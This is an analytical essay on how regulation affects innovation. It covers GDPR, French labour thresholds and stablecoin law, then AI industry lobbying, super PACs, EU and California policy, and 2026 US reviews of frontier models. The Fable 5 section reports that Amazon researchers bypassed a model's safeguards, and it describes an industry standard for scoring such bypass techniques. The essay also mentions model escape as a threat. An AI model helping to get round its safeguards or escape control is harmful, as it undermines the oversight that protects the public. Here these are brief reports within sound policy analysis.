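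*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The paper's model of the market implies that the law reduces both total app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run.

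The halving of new apps is the more worrying figure, since many of the apps that vanished may have had hardly any users. But the study has no control group for either figure. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) criticizes this and the omission of a key variable, and concludes that the study probably overestimates the exits. If Google had removed poor-quality apps from its store in the same months, for instance, the study would have attributed those exits to the GDPR. A control group would be hard to find, because most developers sell the same app inside and outside Europe.

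Research on websites had a better comparison, because a site can treat European visitors differently from others. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the big ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

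The large firms gained from a law they had not asked for, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. But the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, so a study that stopped after one month would have mistaken them for a lasting shift to large firms. The changes lasted only among advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely.

### French firms that stay at 49 employees

The cleanest measurement of regulation's effect on innovation comes from French labour law. A French company with 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and deal with a union representative, duties that smaller companies mostly escape. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, compares otherwise similar firms on either side of this threshold.

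France has an unusually large number of firms with just under 50 employees, and those firms are less likely to innovate. This could be because unambitious firms stop growing at 49 employees. But when foreign demand for firms' exports suddenly rose for reasons outside their control, most firms patented more. Firms just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

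The researchers estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. At the lower rate, the economy would take about 21 years and three months to reach the size it would otherwise reach in 20 years, a delay of 15 months.

The loss was limited to minor inventions. Patents that later inventors cited heavily, or whose text was unusually original, did not decline. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to do so with a major invention, because a minor one would bring the full regulatory burden for little extra revenue. Such threshold laws may therefore prevent many minor inventions without slowing major ones, though the study cannot show that this would hold for safety rules or for firms with thousands of staff.

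### Stablecoins before and after the GENIUS Act

Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The American industry lobbied for a federal law to govern them, and the GENIUS Act became law in July 2025. Issuers must back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, and publish their reserves each month. They may not pay interest to holders. The industry hoped that settling the tokens' legal status would lead banks and shops to accept them, much as the airlines had hoped to benefit from regulation in 1926.

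The value of stablecoins in circulation had been growing quickly for well over a year:

| Date | Approximate value in circulation |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $130 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $205 billion |
| Signing of the Act, July 2025 | $260 billion |
| Early October 2025 | $300 billion |
| End of 2025 | $308 billion |

Growth picked up after the signing, from 3.7% a month in the first half of 2025 to nearly 6% a month until early October, and then almost stopped. From the signing to the end of the year it averaged about 3% a month, slightly less than before the law. People may have bought early because they expected the Act to pass, in which case some of its effect would have come before July.

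The Act's requirements did not have to take effect until January 2027, so any effect it had in 2025 came through expectations. Cryptocurrency prices also changed over the same period, and the administration was friendlier to the industry. Europe shows that rules alone do not create demand. The EU's rules for stablecoins took effect in mid-2024, but tokens tied to the euro still made up well under 1% of the world total in 2025.

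### Four kinds of government action

The histories make more sense when sorted by what the government was doing than by how much it regulated.

| Government action | Kind | What happened to the industry | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research and the 1957 liability cap | Promotion | Probably started sooner | None |
| Drug user fees, 1992 | Promotion, by paying for faster review | Reviews a third shorter | Earlier years, and staffing levels |
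| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Trust-building, with promotion | Grew very fast, for several reasons | None |
| American stent trials | Trust-building and safety burden | Tested stents used more, but fewer and later products | European doctors' use of stents in and out of trials |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Trust-building | Kept growing at about the same rate | Earlier months |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Entry control | Higher fares and less flying, but newer aircraft | Airlines within one state |
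| Drug amendments, 1962 | Safety burden, perhaps with some trust | New drugs fell by half or more | Earlier trend, and Britain |
| Reactor safety rules, 1970s | Safety burden | Slower and costlier, by a disputed amount | South Korea, which differed in other ways |
| GDPR, 2018 | Privacy burden | Fewer new apps, and a short rise in concentration | European and other visitors to the same websites |
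| French rules at 50 employees | Labour burden | 5.7% less innovation, all of it minor | Firms on either side of the line |

Promotion worked when it removed the specific obstacle holding an industry back, such as uninsurable risk or a shortage of reviewers. Removing these obstacles didn't require weakening a safety standard, although the deadlines that came with the user fees may have weakened one in practice.

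Safety requirements and other regulatory burdens mostly slowed growth, by reducing the number of new products rather than sales of old ones. The size of the effect is uncertain in nearly every case. The estimates for nuclear power and apps rest on the weakest comparisons, but they are among those people quote most confidently.

Entry control raised prices and held down output. Capture is most plausible in this category of regulation, which also does the least for safety or speed. The new jets show, though, that protected firms can keep improving their product if they still have to compete with each other.

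Safety rules themselves sped things up only by building trust. The good evidence for this comes from one medical device, and it shows increased use of products that already existed. There is no clear case in these industries of a safety requirement making the next invention arrive sooner.

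## How AI companies have influenced AI policy

AI companies use most of the methods that older industries used to influence their regulators, including lobbying, funding research, backing candidates and hiring former officials. Unlike the railroads and airlines, they disagree publicly about what the rules should be, and each side accuses the other of trying to write them. This makes their influence easy to document, but capture is harder to establish because it also requires that policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry intended and plausibly caused the shift.

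### What experts told researchers in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They sorted the answers into 15 ways companies influence policy. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss and how officials measure them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine said companies control what information officials receive.

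In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" usually means large developers supporting strict rules that shut out competitors. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals, and most of these outcomes would be corrosive capture.

The interviews record what well-informed people believed, and the sample left out the companies' own account. An expert's mention of lobbying does not show that it changed anything. Wei and colleagues do not try to settle which AI policies count as captured, since people disagree about what AI regulation is for. They also question the sincerity of some companies and investors, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that allege capture when doing so suits them.

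### Counting capture in the news

Two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared with one another because the stories concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, or about two stories.

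Deciding which mechanisms to assign to each article was also difficult. Two people read each article separately. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44 and did not overlap for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the label if they could not agree.

The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It includes exaggerating what AI can do, complaining of unfair treatment, and disregarding existing laws. Infringing copyright, for example, does not by itself influence a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a rule. The 249 instances are best used to identify cases to investigate for capture.

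### Who gives agencies evidence

Researchers can more directly check one prediction of Wagner's theory of information capture. If companies overwhelm officials with technical material, the companies' comments on proposed rules should contain a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

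Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than almost every other group. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members did, so companies may leave legal arguments to them.

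Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This is evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, but the method leaves out part of what she described. It compares comments of equal length, although volume is one way a company could overwhelm an agency, and it excludes attached reports. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters, with 709 submissions.

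The study measures what agencies received, so it cannot show which comments officials acted on. It describes research by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups but rejected their advice, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies with charity allies received extra attention, but that attention may therefore have won them little.

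### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Companies can also influence policy through the safety work they publish. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that tests of dangerous capabilities help companies keep oversight voluntary. Developers promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability, and they describe the tests as strong evidence. But when asked about binding law, they stress how young the science is. In 2024 Amodei wrote that its "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier when it asked the US government to help the science mature.

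These positions can be consistent. A company can act on a rough test because a false alarm leads only to some extra precautions, but a law with penalties needs a test that different people can repeat with the same result. However, companies could argue for waiting indefinitely, especially when they do and fund much of the research that would show the science is ready. Their argument would be more persuasive if they said in advance what evidence would be enough.

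Yew and Judge also report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act does exempt free and open-source systems, except in high-risk uses and a few other cases. Academics and small developers wanted open-source protections too, so Google's request does not by itself explain the exemption. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect the public and also help a company avoid regulation. They do not claim that safety techniques fail to work or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

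### What the companies spend on lobbying

American companies have to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, compiled the filings for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
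| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI spend little on lobbying by these standards, but their budgets are growing. In the first quarter they reported $1.6 million and $1 million respectively, records for both companies according to *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026). Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

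*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, well above the $4.4 million in the table, so the two groups probably count spending differently.

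The companies' lobbying totals cover all of their lobbying, and Meta and Google have many concerns besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

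These totals do not show whether the companies pushed for or against regulation. Not all of the money in the 2026 elections opposed it, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign for AI safeguards, had told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Rival super PACs in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its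 support from Anthropic. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, part of the Public First network (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*), on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may matter less than it seems, because a donation that pays for a network's other work frees up its remaining money for campaigns. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

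The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Sledge, using federal records, counts a slightly smaller total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which was 42% of their spending on primaries.

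Neither side clearly won. The network that spent less defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

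These results fit the older research that found little relationship between money and political outcomes. But a super PAC can influence legislators without winning many elections, and election results don't measure that influence. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured strict rules. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

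### Officials who join AI companies, and the reverse

People move between AI companies and governments. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House as an adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios went from the data company Scale AI to run the White House science office.

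In Britain, Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the government's AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded that institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and the former finance minister George Osborne joined OpenAI later that year.

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of the revolving door in the 100 articles they analyzed: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, two in the United States and two in Britain, an official held a stake in a company while in office. A stake is a more direct conflict of interest than a possible future job, because the official gains as soon as the company's value rises.

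The French case has the clearest link to a particular law. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. In 2023, while he was publicly criticising the draft AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models. The timing is suspicious, but France had its own reasons to protect its most promising AI company. France also got only part of what it wanted, since the final Act imposes duties on the developers of these models.

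None of these moves shows that an official did anyone a favour, and nobody has compiled records of decisions about AI comparable to those for patent examiners.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail of its rules for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025 with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Developers wanted fewer and more flexible duties, while human rights groups wanted every developer to assess risks such as discrimination.

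The developers got part of what they asked for. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say each draft was weaker than the one before, until protections for human rights became optional. But the final code, published in July 2025, still includes a commitment for the largest developers to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

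If companies caused the changes, this looks like weak capture, because the public kept a substantial part of the benefit. The drafters may also have thought the law did not support the broader duties. Meta's refusal suggests the code still required more than at least one large developer wanted to do, although a company can get changes to a text and still reject it.

The "simplification" of the AI Act is a stronger candidate for corrosive capture. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, openly asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act. In November the European Commission proposed something close, a delay of up to 16 months to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted the industry's request uncritically.

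It is unclear how much difference the request made. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, several governments already thought that regulation was holding back European growth, and the American government was pressing the EU to relax its technology rules. The delay mainly helped companies that build or use AI for these high-risk purposes. It left the main duties on frontier developers in place, so it is not evidence that the largest AI laboratories controlled the process.

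### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of AI models above a computation and cost threshold to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The AI Now Institute says large parts of the industry fought the bill "with all their might", even though it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

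Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it regulated models by their size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Opponents outside the industry included several Democratic members of Congress and prominent academics. The companies campaigned hard to stop the bill, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed it without their campaign.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. The law added little work for Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. OpenAI, Google and Meta published them too, so that requirement gave Anthropic no great advantage over them.

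SB 53, the weaker law, followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed, which recommended starting with transparency. Sincere disagreement about how much to require explains the law at least as well as capture does. The veto is harder to judge, because the companies' campaign and the governor's stated reasons both favored it.

The companies are still trying to influence state laws. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

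### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically examine frontier developers, and report any such danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. These terms come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

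According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the bill would give a federal judge, not an agency, the power to halt a model. It would also override some state requirements on disclosure and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the disasters that developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can act.

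*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and could close off stronger laws later. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from other safety advocates. The company describes the bill as a version of proposals it had been making openly since June.

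Also in June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its most capable models offline. That gave the company an obvious reason to want a high threshold for blocking a model and review by a judge. Self-interest explains these limits better than concern about safety does, although a company could also sincerely believe that officials should not have this power without review. The compulsory evaluations are harder to explain by self-interest alone, since frontier developers currently submit models to federal testers voluntarily.

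Most of the draft's disputed clauses would limit what governments can do to any developer, including Anthropic's rivals. The draft therefore does not fit the usual accusation against Anthropic, which is that it seeks regulation to hold back competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company can benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Congress has not passed the draft, so it is at most an attempt at capture.

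Leading the Future wants federal law to override state AI laws in general, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. State legislators cannot count on the rivalry between the companies to protect their laws if both sides would accept a federal bill that replaces them.

### Permission to slow down together

Some AI leaders have asked for slower development, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported these events in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,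 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows the economic basis for the subscribers' suspicion. Two developers can each spend $5 billion to release their next model six months early. If only one does, it takes $8 billion of profit from the other. If both do, each has spent $5 billion and taken no profit from the other.

| | The other releases early | The other waits |
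|---|---|---|
| **Release early** | Lose $5 billion | Gain $3 billion |
| **Wait** | Lose $8 billion | No change |

Each developer does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. A binding agreement to wait would leave each $5 billion better off, even if neither cared about safety. Their customers would get the better models six months later. Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of sincere concern about safety, because a company interested only in profit might want one too.

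A developer that waits alone provides better evidence, since in this example it loses $8 billion if its rival goes ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The sacrifice may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

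Whether a waiver would favour the industry depends on what it allows. Letting developers share test results and warnings about attacks would not restrict anyone's output, but letting them agree on release dates would give incumbents the kind of control over supply that Stigler expected industries to seek from the state, even if they wanted it for safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are legal without letting developers agree to hold back their models.

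## Whether governments have sped up or slowed frontier AI since 2025

In 2025 the US government set out to speed up AI. In the summer of 2026 it kept two of the most capable models from most customers, one for 18 days and the other for 13. Neither fact shows whether frontier AI has come earlier or later than it otherwise would have. Private companies were already spending far more than the government, and they could continue research while a release was delayed.

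### Permits, land and contracts

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more than 90 federal actions but provided no funding, so its effect depends on what agencies did next. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the plan as part of a wider turn away from AI safety among democracies. The G7 countries' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

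On the day he presented the plan, Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for large data centres, such as those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. Federal environmental review applies mainly to projects that use federal land, money or permits, so many data centres on private land never needed it. Their usual obstacles are local opposition, grid connections and shortages of equipment such as turbines, which faster federal permits do little to solve.

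In July 2025 the Energy Department also offered land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres. It hoped the centres would be running by the end of 2027, so they are very unlikely to have contributed to any model released by December 2026.

Contracts brought money sooner. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Kraus reports that Anthropic's revenue was then more than $333 million a month and OpenAI's more than $10 billion a year, so the maximum equaled about 18 days of revenue for Anthropic and a week for OpenAI. A contract can also lead to much larger orders or to a dispute. Anthropic and the administration have since fought at length over how officials may use the company's models.

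Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. The department announced $320 million for it the next month and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including several frontier developers. The programme mostly applies AI to science, so it adds to demand for existing models. It could also help developers build new models if they are allowed to train on the data.

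In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law covers decisions such as hiring and lending. Striking it down would make some AI products cheaper to sell but would hardly speed up the training of frontier models.

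### One day's private spending

The four defence contracts and the first Genesis money total at most $1.12 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day, much of it in data centres. The comparison is rough because the contracts could run for more than a year and some of the data centres serve ordinary cloud customers. But even if the companies had invested half as much, the public money would equal only about two days of their investment.

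Tax relief was probably worth more. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $210 million that year, compared with about $109 million under the previous rules. The extra $101 million is an advance, since the company has less to deduct later, but a developer in a hurry may value it highly. The relief applies to all kinds of equipment, so Congress may have passed it without AI in mind.

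It is unknown how much of the private investment depended on any of this. Kraus dates the rush to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, two years before Trump returned to office. In those months, Google's managers declared a "code red" and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. In older industries, government promotion worked when it removed the obstacle holding companies back, as the liability cap did for nuclear power. For AI, that obstacle is most likely electricity, and federal help with it had produced little computing power by the end of 2026.

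### How a deregulator came to review models

The Trump administration began by removing federal oversight of frontier models. It rescinded President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training and share safety test results. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that restricting AI would be "paralyzing" for a technology of rare promise, Kraus reports.

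Then the models became good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it, saying it was too great a cybersecurity threat to release. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a personal newsletter, traces the policy change to that announcement. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) links the change to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The reversal was probably easier because officials who disliked AI regulation could act on this threat as a matter of national security without accepting the wider case for safety rules.

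Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

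Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls Trump's executive order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far. The order encourages companies to give the government access to their models before selling them, which Biden's order did not. But these reviews are voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting requirements were compulsory, so the government can examine models more closely but has less legal power to make companies cooperate.

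### Eighteen days without Fable

Within ten days, the government found another source for that power. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with strong safeguards. A source close to the company said it had told officials the date several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, according to the Anthropic source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. Anthropic did not, and that evening the government put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable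 way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Whether the flaw justified this is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same software vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report described. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government had not published its directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it, so outsiders could not check the government's reasons.

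The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The shutdown delayed sales of a model that already existed. It could have delayed later models by reducing revenue and taking up engineers' time, and most of all by shutting out Anthropic's own staff, since many of its foreign-born employees need the models for their work. But any direct delay to the company's research could not have been much longer than 18 days, and would have been that long only if all research had stopped.

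### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI negotiated with the government before the general release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The government dropped its objections on 7 July, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

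The delay came to 13 days, but the government may not have caused all of it. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI meant to spend two more weeks having people attack the model before launch. Only OpenAI knows whether it would have waited for those tests without the review. The review added almost no delay if OpenAI would have waited anyway, and the full 13 days if it would have launched on 26 June and tested afterwards.

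The restrictions fell on the leading developers. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level Mythos had set. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) noted that Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's general release. The reviews gave the firms trying to catch up a little time rather than protecting the incumbents.

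The companies' own delays in the same year were at least as long as the government's:

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Who chose it | What waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 under export controls, 12–30 June | 18 days | US government | All customer access |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved companies, 26 June–9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release |
| OpenAI's pause, announced on 18 August | 2 weeks | OpenAI | Some AI training |
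| Anthropic's next model, November to January | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic | One large training run |

OpenAI paused partly because its own safety policy required it. According to Fortune (2026), the company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which the policy committed it to stop development. The government had also just switched off a competitor's product, which might have made OpenAI readier to stop, so the pause may not have been entirely voluntary.

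### The certainty companies wanted

Both developers released their models, and both wanted a more predictable process the next time. Altman called the review "a very productive process" on television, but he had told employees that a customer list chosen by the government was not sustainable, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process.

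Officials described their own role inconsistently. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. A person familiar with the Fable case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", even though the June order says it creates no licences.

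Much of the confusion arose because nobody had agreed how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before officials should act. A source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said that an agreed standard might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique for bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. These companies know the most about the problem, but if officials adopt their standard, the companies will have written the test for when the government intervenes, which is a familiar opportunity for regulatory capture.

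*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Repeated reviews should make the process more predictable, but the administration was still divided between officials who wanted some oversight and others, such as Sacks, who feared that it would slow development or reduce competition. A new presidential task force had 120 days to recommend what came next, so a company planning a spring release could not know which rules it would face.

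### Europe

European rules have had little known effect on when developers train their models. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these duties requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model.

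The clearest delay to a European launch came from privacy law. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. It launched a limited version in March 2025, about nine months later, a far longer delay than customers faced for Fable or GPT-5.6. Meta kept developing its models and selling them elsewhere, so the delay probably did little to slow frontier development.

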